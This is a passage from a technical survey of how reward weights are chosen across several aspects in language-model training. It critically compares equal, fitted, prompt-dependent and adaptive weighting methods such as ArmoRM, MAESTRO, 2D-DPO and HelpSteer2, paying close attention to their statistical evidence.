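Searching for weights on one set of pairs and reporting the result on a separate set prevents lucky choices from inflating the result. For their reward models, Winata and colleagues tuned and tested on separate datasets. For summaries, question answering and image captions, they tuned on 30% of the data and tested on the rest.

Splitting a benchmark makes the reported figure less precise. With half of RewardBench's items in the test set, the standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.7 points. Cross-validation avoids this loss by dividing the items into, say, five parts, searching on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been the test set. If the five searches find very different weights with similar accuracy, the data don't determine the weights well. Items that share a prompt or template should stay in the same part, or the test set will contain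 near copies of the search data.

A held-out part of the same benchmark shares its biases. To find out whether a negative weight on verbosity reflects what readers want, the developer needs pairs from another source, preferably with prompts like those the model will receive in use. Winata and colleagues' test comes closer to this because their tuning pairs and RewardBench came from different collections. But many of their candidate reward models already ranked high on RewardBench, so the selection of models may still have favoured it.

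A search that trains a policy for each choice of weights also needs held-out data. If a developer trains ten policies and keeps the one with the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, that win rate is no longer a fair estimate. With a standard error of about one point and independent errors, the best-scoring of ten equally good policies would look, on average, 1.5 points better than it is. That is more than the 0.9 points 2D-DPO gained over ordinary DPO on Qwen2. Li and colleagues don't report how they selected their weights, so it is unclear whether this problem affects their results.

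### The case for equal weights

Equal weights require no search and can't overfit. They are also hard to improve on when the aspects are highly correlated, because moving weight between such aspects barely changes the ranking of responses.

In Winata and colleagues' machine translation experiments, weights chosen by Bayesian optimization did no better than equal weights. They tuned the weights on human ratings from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on ratings from 2023. For metrics that compare a translation with a reference, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.819 with the tuned weights and 0.824 with equal weights. For metrics that don't use a reference, it was 0.801 with both. The search used more than 150,000 rated translations, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

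The search did help in question answering, where it raised the correlation from 0.449 to 0.512, and on RewardBench, where it gained the one point mentioned above. The question-answering metrics in the main results varied widely in quality, with correlations from about 0.30 to 0.49 on the combined data, so equal weights let the poor metrics dilute the good ones. Searched weights seem most useful when some scores are much less reliable than others.

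Equal weights also make sense only if a higher score is better on every aspect. Equal weights on all five HelpSteer2 aspects would reward a response for being long and difficult to read. The developer still has to decide which aspects to include and whether each should raise or lower the reward. If the scores have different spreads, equal weights don't give the aspects equal influence.

A developer who plans to use searched weights can also test equal weights on the same held-out data. If the difference is within the margin of error, the results don't show that the searched weights are better. Neither the HelpSteer2 paper nor the 2D-DPO paper includes this comparison, so their published weights are evidence of what worked well enough but not of how much each aspect matters.

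## Fitting weights to preferences, and changing them during training

A search for the most accurate weight vector counts only whether each preference pair is ranked correctly. Regression also uses the size of the score differences, and calculates the weights instead of trying candidates. Other methods vary the weights between prompts or training steps, or leave them to be set when the model is used.

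### Logistic regression on score differences

Suppose that people choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and that a response's hidden reward is the weighted sum of its aspect scores. The probability of the choice in pair $n$ is then $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n)$, where $\mathbf{d}_n$ again holds the chosen response's aspect scores minus the rejected one's. The best-fitting weights make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so they maximize the log-likelihood

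$$\ell(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n)$$

This is logistic regression on score differences. Unlike accuracy, the log-likelihood changes smoothly and has no false peaks, so a program can find the maximum by following the gradient

$$\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(1 - \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n)\big)\,\mathbf{d}_n$$

Each pair moves the weights towards its score differences, and most strongly when the current weights rank the two responses in the wrong order. If the fitted weight on correctness is 0.8, a response that leads by one point on correctness and ties on everything else should win 69% of the time.

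When some weight vector puts every pair in the right order, the likelihood has no maximum. The weights (1, 1, 0) did this in the earlier example with five pairs. The model gives the five choices a joint probability of 27% with (1, 1, 0), 82% with (3, 3, 0) and 99.98% with (10, 10, 0), so an unrestricted fit keeps enlarging the weights. Developers can prevent this by subtracting a penalty on large weights, such as $\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$.

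Weights fitted to few pairs are imprecise. If the score differences on an aspect have a standard deviation of 1 and $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ averages 0.2, the standard error of the weight is about $1/\sqrt{0.2N}$ for $N$ pairs, or 0.2 for 130 pairs and 0.02 for 10,000. Correlation between aspects increases the standard error. If the differences in helpfulness and correctness were as closely correlated as the scores themselves are in HelpSteer2, the standard errors would triple. With 130 pairs, a true weight of 0.5 would then be estimated as negative about one time in five.

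### Fitted and equal weights in REMOR

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) fitted weights to human votes to train a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. Eight of the reward's nine parts measure how much of a review consists of a certain kind of content, such as criticism or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measures word overlap between the review and the paper, as a stand-in for relevance. Voters compared two reviews, written by humans or AI systems, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

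The researchers tried several ways of fitting the weights and tested them by cross-validation on 130 samples. F1 measures how well the weights predicted the votes, with 1 as a perfect score. The scale of the weights differs from column to column, so only the ratios within a column are meaningful:

| Aspect | Logistic regression | Regression with ties, no negative weights | Winner must score higher | Used in training |
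|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Importance and relevance | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Materials and methods | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Praise | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Presentation | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Results and discussion | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Suggestions | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
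| Word overlap | 1.21 | 19.09 | 2.27 | 8.67 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Ordinary logistic regression gave five aspects negative weights. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not consider this sensible, so they fitted a model that allows ties and rules out negative weights. They then rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1, made them add up to nine, and smoothed them so that none was exactly zero.

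The rescaling subtracts the smallest weight from all the others, which can change how the weights rank reviews. For the logistic regression, it changed the weight on criticism from −0.20 to 0.66 and lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.33. The subtraction did not affect the weights used in training, because the smallest was already zero.

Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people do not favour criticism in reviews, but the method that required the winner of each vote to score higher gave criticism the second-largest weight. With so few votes and nine aspects, the choice of method can determine whether an aspect seems to matter.

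They then used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model with the fitted weights and another with equal weights. These are the average rewards on about 5,500 papers:

| Reviews from | Reward with equal weights | Reward with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.654 | 0.285 |
| Model trained with equal weights | 3.884 | 0.470 |
| Model trained with fitted weights | 2.614 | 0.670 |

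Each model did best on the reward it was trained on. The model trained with equal weights also scored higher on every aspect except word overlap. When the researchers read the reviews, they judged that model's better because the other's were too long and repetitive, but they did not run a blinded comparison with human readers. The test may also have favoured equal weights, since both models had first trained on reviews selected for a high reward with equal weights.

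Word overlap is a likely cause of the long reviews. It made up about four fifths of the fitted reward, and a longer review can repeat more of the paper's words. People had voted on ordinary reviews, and human reviews of these papers had an average overlap score of 0.026. Training with the fitted weights raised the average to 0.063, and to 0.152 on a second set of papers. A weight that predicts choices between ordinary reviews may no longer reflect people's preferences when training raises a score that far.

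A developer could collect new votes on the trained model's output and fit the weights again. Liu, Kong and Zhang's *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* describes a method that alternates in this way between fitting non-negative weights to human preferences and updating the policy. They tested it on simulated robots, where success is easy to measure, so it is unclear how well the method would work for written answers.

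### Weights that depend on the prompt

A single weight vector assumes that people have the same priorities for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily for prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers and much less for mathematics problems. Their reward model, ArmoRM, calculates new weights for each prompt:

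1. Llama 3 8B, already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, reads the prompt and response. A linear layer predicts ratings on 19 aspects, using training data from eight datasets.
2. The model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, $r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k r_{\text{verb}}$. The researchers choose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
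3. A small network called the gate takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights $g_k(x)$ that add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum $R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,r'_k(x,y)$.

The researchers trained the gate on ten preference datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the rest of the model frozen. If the gate gave every prompt the same weights, training it would be logistic regression on score differences, with weights that cannot be negative. The verbosity correction partly lifts that restriction because it can lower the reward for a longer response.

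The gate takes only the prompt as input, so both responses in a pair get the same weights. If it also took the response as input, it could raise the reward by putting more weight on the aspects where that response scored well.

ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench with the older test sets counted at half weight. The Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6%, and the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3%. Compared with its starting model, ArmoRM gained about 11 to 12 points on reasoning and on the harder chat items but lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat. The main results do not include a version with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the 19 ratings and the additional data as well as from the gate.

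Varying weights also make a reward model harder to describe. *HelpSteer2* could publish its weights as five numbers, but ArmoRM's gate produces a different set for every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, does not summarize the gate as a single direction in the model's hidden state, because that would be misleading.

### Does a high score show that an aspect mattered?

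Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, also predict weights from the prompt, but they derive the training targets differently. They score each preferred response $y^+$ with a separate reward model for each aspect and convert the rewards into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{\,r_k(x,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j(x,y^+)/\tau}}$$

A small language model then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. The researchers set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.1, which makes the largest reward dominate. They reason that people preferred the response because it balanced the aspects well, so its scores should reveal the right balance.

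This doesn't follow, because the formula doesn't use the rejected response's scores. Suppose two answers to a mathematics question both get 0.9 for harmlessness, but the preferred answer gets 0.6 for helpfulness and the rejected one gets 0.2. Only helpfulness can explain the choice, yet the formula gives harmlessness 95% of the weight, since $e^{9}/(e^{9}+e^{6}) \approx 0.95$. Logistic regression would use the score differences, 0 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness, so this pair would provide no information about the harmlessness weight.

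The formula also compares rewards that may not share a zero point. Adding a constant to all the rewards from one Bradley-Terry model leaves the preferences it predicts unchanged, but with $\tau = 0.1$, adding 0.2 multiplies that aspect's weight relative to the others by 7.4. Training on many similar prompts does not solve this problem, because the loss is lowest when the adapter outputs the softmax of the average rewards. An aspect on which preferred answers usually score high therefore gets a large weight whether or not it influences people's choices.

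A high score could still be informative if the writers put more effort into the aspects that mattered for that prompt. To test this, a developer would need to check whether preferred responses score higher on the aspect than rejected responses to similar prompts.

Liu and colleagues did get much better results with the predicted weights than with equal weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with separate rewards for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4o judged the answers:

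| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| PPO with one overall reward | 39.8% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Equal weights on four rewards | 44.8% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Predicted weights on four rewards | 50.4% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

The equal-weights run did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three tests, so it may have had problems unrelated to the choice of weights. Testing the adapter's average weights on every prompt, or shuffling its weights between prompts, would help. If either worked as well as the predicted weights, the gain would not come from adapting to the prompt.

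The paper also offers a proof that adaptive weights are better, which compares lower bounds on the shortfall from the best policy. The bound is lower for predicted weights than for fixed weights, but that doesn't mean the shortfall itself is small. The proof also assumes that the softmax targets are the correct weights, which is the point in question.

### Rewarding progress on the Pareto front

The weights can also change during training. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights cannot reach every point on a Pareto front, and they propose two methods. The simpler one uses hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of models covers.

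With two aspects, each model covers a rectangle from a reference point up to its scores. With zero as the reference point, the earlier models X (scores of 4 and 1) and Y (1 and 4) together cover an area of $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$. Adding Z, with 2.2 on both aspects, increases this area by 1.44, so hypervolume rewards Z even though it would not be the best of the three under any fixed weights.

After each training step, the program tests the policy on validation data and calculates $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$, the volume that the new result adds to the best results so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

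$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

The factor is 0.5 if the policy has added nothing, and approaches 2 after a large improvement. It multiplies the whole weighted sum, so it leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged and in effect adjusts the size of the updates.

Even this effect should disappear under standard GRPO, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Yet in GRPO runs with half the weight on accuracy, the method appeared to raise accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shorten answers from 701 to 619 tokens. With a quarter of the weight on accuracy, answers grew from 650 to 731 tokens. If the runs used the standard division, differences this large can arise by chance.

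REINFORCE, an older algorithm, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor can make a difference there. The method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% with half the weight on accuracy, and from 77.8% to 79.0% with a quarter, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8% with equal weights. REINFORCE runs varied a lot, so the researchers ran each setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

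### Weights based on gradients

The other method does change the ratios. Let $J_i$ be the expected reward on aspect $i$ and $\nabla J_i$ its gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that reward fastest. After each batch, the program calculates

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

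where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. $I_i$ is large if an aspect has a strong gradient that also improves the other aspects. For a small step, the sum of all the expected rewards rises roughly in proportion to $\sum_i w_i I_i$, so giving more weight to aspects with a large $I_i$ makes the sum rise faster.

Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy, (0.8, 0.2) for clarity and (−0.5, 0.5) for conciseness. Their sum is (1.3, 0.7), so $I$ is 1.30, 1.18 and −0.30. With equal starting weights and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.352, 0.348 and 0.300. Conciseness loses weight because its gradient conflicts with the others.

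The rule therefore responds to conflict differently from COVER, which adds weight to an aspect at risk of falling behind. If safety conflicted with helpfulness and several related aspects, the gradient-based rule could reduce the weight on safety. The rule also still reflects a judgement about what matters, because it aims to raise the plain sum of the rewards, so doubling the scale of one reward would change the weights.

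Lu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. The table gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and clarity:

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, half on accuracy | Equal fixed weights | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 831, 0.948 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
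| REINFORCE | 76.4%, 1,375, 0.830 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 81.5%, 1,100, 0.905 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

RLOO is a variant that compares each response with the average of the others. The method did best with REINFORCE, where it raised accuracy by about four percentage points and shortened the answers.

The advantage with GRPO is less certain, because these runs used a decaying learning rate and almost no limit on the size of updates. With the more usual settings of the hypervolume experiments, the fixed-weight run with a quarter of the weight on accuracy did almost exactly as well as the gradient-based method. Better training settings may therefore improve results as much as changing the weights does.

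The gradient-based runs reached their best results an average of 6.1 steps sooner, out of about 70. But each run took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors, versus 14 for the hypervolume method, even though the researchers calculated the separate gradients only for the middle layers. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently lowered accuracy, and both methods had limited benefits.

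### Constraints that set their own weights

Sometimes a developer can say how good an aspect must be but not how much it is worth. Constrained training maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring the average on another, such as safety, to reach a threshold $c$. The usual technique introduces a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$ and trains the policy on

$$R = s_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{safe}}$$

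After each batch, with average safety $\bar s_{\text{safe}}$ and step size $\eta$, the program updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \bar s_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

The multiplier acts as the weight on safety. It rises while the policy misses the threshold and falls once the policy exceeds it. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at zero:

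| Batch | Average safety | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.65 |

If training settles at $\lambda = 0.7$, the last small gain in average safety lowers helpfulness by 0.7 points per point of safety. The developer learns this ratio from training instead of setting it beforehand.

Choosing the threshold still requires judgement. If the policy can't reach it, the multiplier keeps rising until helpfulness hardly counts. The multiplier also reacts with a delay, so training can swing around the threshold. Where the Pareto front curves inwards, the policy may jump between two very different solutions, because each training step still uses a weighted sum.

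A threshold on the average score also allows some very bad responses. A policy that scores 4 on seven responses out of eight and 0 on the eighth averages 3.5. To prevent this, the developer could instead limit the share of responses that fall below a minimum safety score.

### Models that take the weights as input

A developer who wants to offer several trade-offs can train one model that reads the weights as part of its input, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each weight vector. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts the weights in the prompt as plain text, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the program draws a weight vector for each prompt, adds it to the text and uses the same weights to calculate the reward.

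The result depends on which weight vectors the model is trained on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, often a Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two aspects, the parameters (5, 5) produce mostly even splits, (1, 1) makes every split equally likely, and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme splits. In Lee and colleagues' tests, (5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humor and helpfulness.

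Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution during training. Each round works as follows:

1. The program draws weight vectors for eight prompts, and the policy writes a response to each.
2. For each aspect, the program converts the responses' rewards into approximate ranks between 0 and 1, so that an aspect with larger numbers does not dominate. It then calculates each response's weighted total.
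3. If totals tend to be low when aspect $i$ has a large weight, the program raises the distribution's setting $\alpha_i$, so that large weights on that aspect become more common. The update is $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$, where $\hat g_i$ estimates how much raising $\alpha_i$ would raise the average total.
4. The program draws weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution and updates the policy with PPO on the weighted rewards.

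The researchers call this distribution adversarial because it shifts towards the weights on which the policy does worst. But a low total doesn't necessarily mean the policy needs more training, because when two aspects conflict, even the best possible response under evenly split weights may get a lower total than a response that has to satisfy only one aspect.

The researchers tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. On BeaverTails, its range of outcomes for harmlessness and helpfulness had a hypervolume of 10.6, compared with 9.5 for the closest competitor, Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models. At the weights where each method did worst, MAESTRO averaged a reward of 0.76 and Bone Soups 0.41. On summaries, the hypervolumes were nearly equal (1.478 and 1.470), and MAESTRO did worse than Bone Soups when each was measured at its worst weights.

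Much of the improvement over competing methods may come from training directly on the weighted reward. When the researchers replaced the changing distribution with fixed ones, performance fell modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness and much more for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when reward models not used in training scored the same responses, which makes reward hacking a less likely explanation.

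### Data and compute

The methods differ in what they need besides aspect scores:

| Method | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Preference pairs with aspect scores for both responses | Seconds on a laptop once the scores exist |
| ArmoRM's gate | Ratings from 8 datasets and preference pairs from 10 | One pass of an 8B model over the data, a linear fit on a CPU, and 10,000 small training steps on one GPU |
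| Preference Orchestrator | Preferred responses and a reward model for each aspect | Training a small language model, then the policy |
| Hypervolume factor | A reward for each aspect, starting weights and validation data | 14 hours on eight H200s |
| Gradient-based weights | A reward for each aspect | 24 hours on eight H200s |
| Constraint with a multiplier | A reward for each aspect and a threshold | About one ordinary training run |
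| MAESTRO | A reward for each aspect | 9 hours on one A100 |

The training times come from different models and tasks, so they are not directly comparable. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training 11 separate models took 102 GPU hours, or about 9 hours each. MAESTRO therefore took about as many GPU hours as a single model with fixed weights.

Only logistic regression and ArmoRM's gate learn the weights from people's choices between responses. The other methods base the weights on a formula or a threshold, or let the user choose them.

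### What the user has to choose

With a model like MAESTRO, the developer still chooses the aspects and reward models, but the user decides how much of one aspect to give up for another. When asked which animals someone could hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. With the weight split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, it also advised the person to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

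The percentages are hard to interpret in advance. MAESTRO trains the policy on the original rewards, so "50% harmless, 50% helpful" gives the two aspects equal influence only if their rewards vary equally. Changing the weights can also make both aspects worse, since many settings in the summarization test did worse on both than some other setting. A user will probably learn more from comparing a few answers than from the percentages.

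Liu and colleagues argue that users often struggle to find a good balance for a given prompt, so their adapter suggests one when the user states no preference. Developers may also not want to leave every trade-off to users. Anyone who can edit MAESTRO's prefix can set harmlessness to 0%, so a developer who wants a minimum level of safety has to enforce it separately, for example by adding the weights on the server and restricting their range.

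## Does training on several aspects beat training on one?

Li and colleagues tested this fairly directly in their work on 2D-DPO. They trained a second version, 1D-DPO, on the same prompts and responses with the same sentence-by-sentence loss, but gave helpfulness a weight of 1 and the other four aspects a weight of 0. Any difference between the two versions should therefore come from the extra aspects and their weights.

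| Model | Method | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1D-DPO | 29.8% (27.4 to 32.0) | 31.07% | 7.31 |
| | 2D-DPO | 30.3% (28.4 to 32.7) | 31.51% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1D-DPO | 26.7% (24.4 to 28.5) | 31.78% | 7.34 |
| | 2D-DPO | 27.0% (25.1 to 29.0) | 32.06% | 7.44 |

2D-DPO is slightly ahead in all six comparisons. An interval of two points either way implies a standard error of about one point for each Arena-Hard score. Because both models answered the same 500 prompts, some of the error cancels when we compare them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about one point, twice the larger of the two Arena-Hard gaps. A half-point gap would need about 8,000 prompts to reach two standard errors.

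The other tests give similarly weak evidence. Before the correction for length, the AlpacaEval win rates differ by two questions out of 805 for Qwen2 and by three for Llama 3. Most of the MT-Bench gap for Qwen2 comes from the second turn of each conversation, where the model scored 6.61 before either kind of training, 6.48 after 1D-DPO and 6.68 after 2D-DPO.

The six wins come from only two pairs of trained models, and a model that happens to turn out slightly better will tend to do better on all three tests. Two wins out of two would happen by chance one time in four, whereas six out of six would happen one time in 64 if the comparisons were independent.

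Li and colleagues don't report repeat runs, which would show how much scores vary between training runs. With $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, 2D-DPO scored 27.4%, 28.6% and 28.0% on Arena-Hard. The lower score at 0.5 seems unlikely to be a real effect of $\beta$, so chance alone may move a score by about a point.

The comparison also favours 2D-DPO because only 2D-DPO had weights to tune. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers chose those weights by Arena-Hard score. If they did, that selection alone could explain gaps this small.

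### Helpfulness as an overall score

1D-DPO trains only on helpfulness, which is a broad aspect. Li and colleagues justify this choice by saying that helpfulness "measures overall performance". A judge who rates a sentence for helpfulness can take its accuracy and clarity into account, so the experiment compares one broad score with a weighted sum of five scores. Few developers would want a model trained on clarity alone, though it would probably do much worse.

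The weighted sum also has a finer scale. 2D-DPO's weighted sum can take 41 values between 0 and 4, while a helpfulness rating can take only five. The method sorts the sentences by score and drops some of them. With helpfulness alone, many sentences tie, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Adding scores also averages out some of the judge's errors. A developer could get both benefits without new aspects by asking the judge for five separate helpfulness ratings and averaging them. The result would have 21 possible values and less noise than a single rating. 2D-DPO wasn't compared with this baseline, so its small lead doesn't show that the other four aspects contributed anything beyond these two benefits.

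Li and colleagues also scored the trained Qwen2 models' answers on each of the five aspects, using the same prompts that produced the training labels. 2D-DPO did best on all five, which is expected because it was the only method trained on all of them. But the methods hardly differed on correctness, which had the largest weight. The researchers suggest that Qwen2's earlier training had already covered correctness and safety.

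### Better reward models from helpfulness alone

The Nvidia team behind HelpSteer2 got the opposite result with reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one regression reward model to predict all five aspects and another to predict only helpfulness. Both used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Training ratings | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
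|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five aspects | 92.4% | 95.0% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0% | 97.2% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on helpfulness avoids possible conflicts among the five training objectives. It also produces a single number directly, so nobody has to choose weights.

Poor weights can't explain the five-aspect model's lower score. The researchers tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about 4.1 million in all, and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench itself. One of those combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so the model's helpfulness output alone scored no higher than the best combination's 92.4%. Either learning to predict the other aspects made its helpfulness predictions slightly worse, or the gap comes from chance or the training settings.

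Chance is a plausible explanation for the 0.6-point gap, which is about one standard error of a single RewardBench score. The whole gap comes from the Chat category, since the differences in the other three categories cancel out. If Chat has about 400 items, the two models differ there by about nine items.

The models also used different learning rates, $10^{-6}$ for all five aspects and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues tried three rates for each model and compared four saved versions of each run on RewardBench, so each reported score is the best of about twelve. Other choices had larger effects than the number of aspects. For their best model before a final adjustment, adding back the 10% of preference pairs with the most annotator disagreement lowered the score from 93.7% to 92.7%.

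This result is compatible with the one for 2D-DPO. RewardBench only tests the ranking of existing responses, and a good overall rating is well suited to that. The 2D-DPO tests evaluate what a language model writes after training. Both gaps are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Getting more from a single label

The same researchers also collected overall preferences for the HelpSteer2 response pairs. For each pair, three to five annotators chose the better response and rated it slightly better, better or much better. Their guidelines were to consider instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to favour the higher priority when two conflicted. Each label therefore already combines several aspects, which the annotator weighs afresh for each pair using the developer's written priorities.

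These preferences correlate strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two responses. But they also add information the ratings lack, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

To measure the value of this information, Wang and colleagues further trained their helpfulness-only reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight. The model scored 93.7% on RewardBench when trained on the new preferences, but only 92.9%, no better than before, when trained on preferences derived from the old helpfulness ratings.

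The difference was larger when they trained a language model with DPO. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 52.8% on Arena-Hard after training on the new preferences and 47.7% after training on the converted ratings. Both scores were below the 55.7% it had scored before this training, but the 5.1-point gap between them is ten times the gap between 2D-DPO and 1D-DPO on Qwen2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's length-controlled win rates were 40.4% with the new preferences and 32.6% with the converted ratings.

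The two sets of labels may not cover exactly the same pairs, because different pairs end in ties. Even so, the result suggests that a developer with a fixed annotation budget could gain more from a careful overall comparison than from adding more aspects.

### Scoring errors where they occur

An earlier method, Fine-Grained RLHF, changed both the number of aspects and the places where the model receives its reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark errors in answers to factual questions. They trained three reward models on the marks:

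- One scores each part of a sentence for relevance, repetition and coherence.
- Another scores each sentence for factual accuracy.
- The last scores the whole answer for completeness.

During PPO training, the policy receives each reward at the end of the text it applies to. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total for an answer is

$$R = \sum_k w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} R_k(j)$$

where $R_k(j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for segment $j$, and $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores. An answer with four sentences and seven sentence parts collects seven relevance rewards, four accuracy rewards and one completeness reward. Equal weights would therefore not give the three aspects equal influence, even if all the scores had the same spread.

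Wu and colleagues compared training on detailed rewards, which covered three types of error, with ordinary reinforcement learning on overall preferences from the same annotators. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes per question, as did comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better. The model trained on detailed rewards did better on all three types of error in both human and automatic evaluation.

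This result can help a developer decide how to use annotators' time, but the two models differed in more than the number of aspects. One learned from annotations that marked three types of error at particular places in a single answer, and the other learned from overall comparisons between answers. The evaluation also used the same error categories as the detailed rewards, which favours the model trained on them.

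A second experiment shows how much the placement of rewards can matter. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, to write less toxic text. The only aspect was toxicity, measured by an automatic scorer that gives a text $y$ a score $P(y)$ from 0 to 1. One version received the reward $1 - P(y)$ at the end of the text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. Added up over $n$ sentences, these rewards are

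$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[P(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \dots y_j)\big] = P(\text{no text}) - P(y)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the two versions' total rewards differ only by a constant and rank complete texts identically. But sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more. The researchers sampled four texts per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores over the prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with sentence rewards (means of three runs).

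Rewarding each sentence nearly doubled the improvement without adding an aspect or changing the total. When a method that scores sentences on several aspects beats ordinary preference training, the gain may therefore come from scoring sentences rather than from using several aspects. The comparison between 2D-DPO and 1D-DPO avoids this problem because both versions score sentences.

### Training on one aspect at a time

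Another approach is to train on the aspects in turn. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, begin with ordinary DPO on one aspect's preferences. In the next round, their method (SPO) trains on another aspect while trying to preserve what the model has learned. For two aspects, the loss on a pair in the second round is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\,\phi_1\big)$$

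Here $\phi_1$ is the amount by which the first round raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and $\phi_2$ is the same quantity for the current round. The update is stronger if the first round favoured the response that is now chosen, which makes $\phi_1$ positive, and weaker if it favoured the other response. $\phi_1$ resembles the margin in MODPO, but SPO computes it from the previous round's model and so needs no separate reward model.

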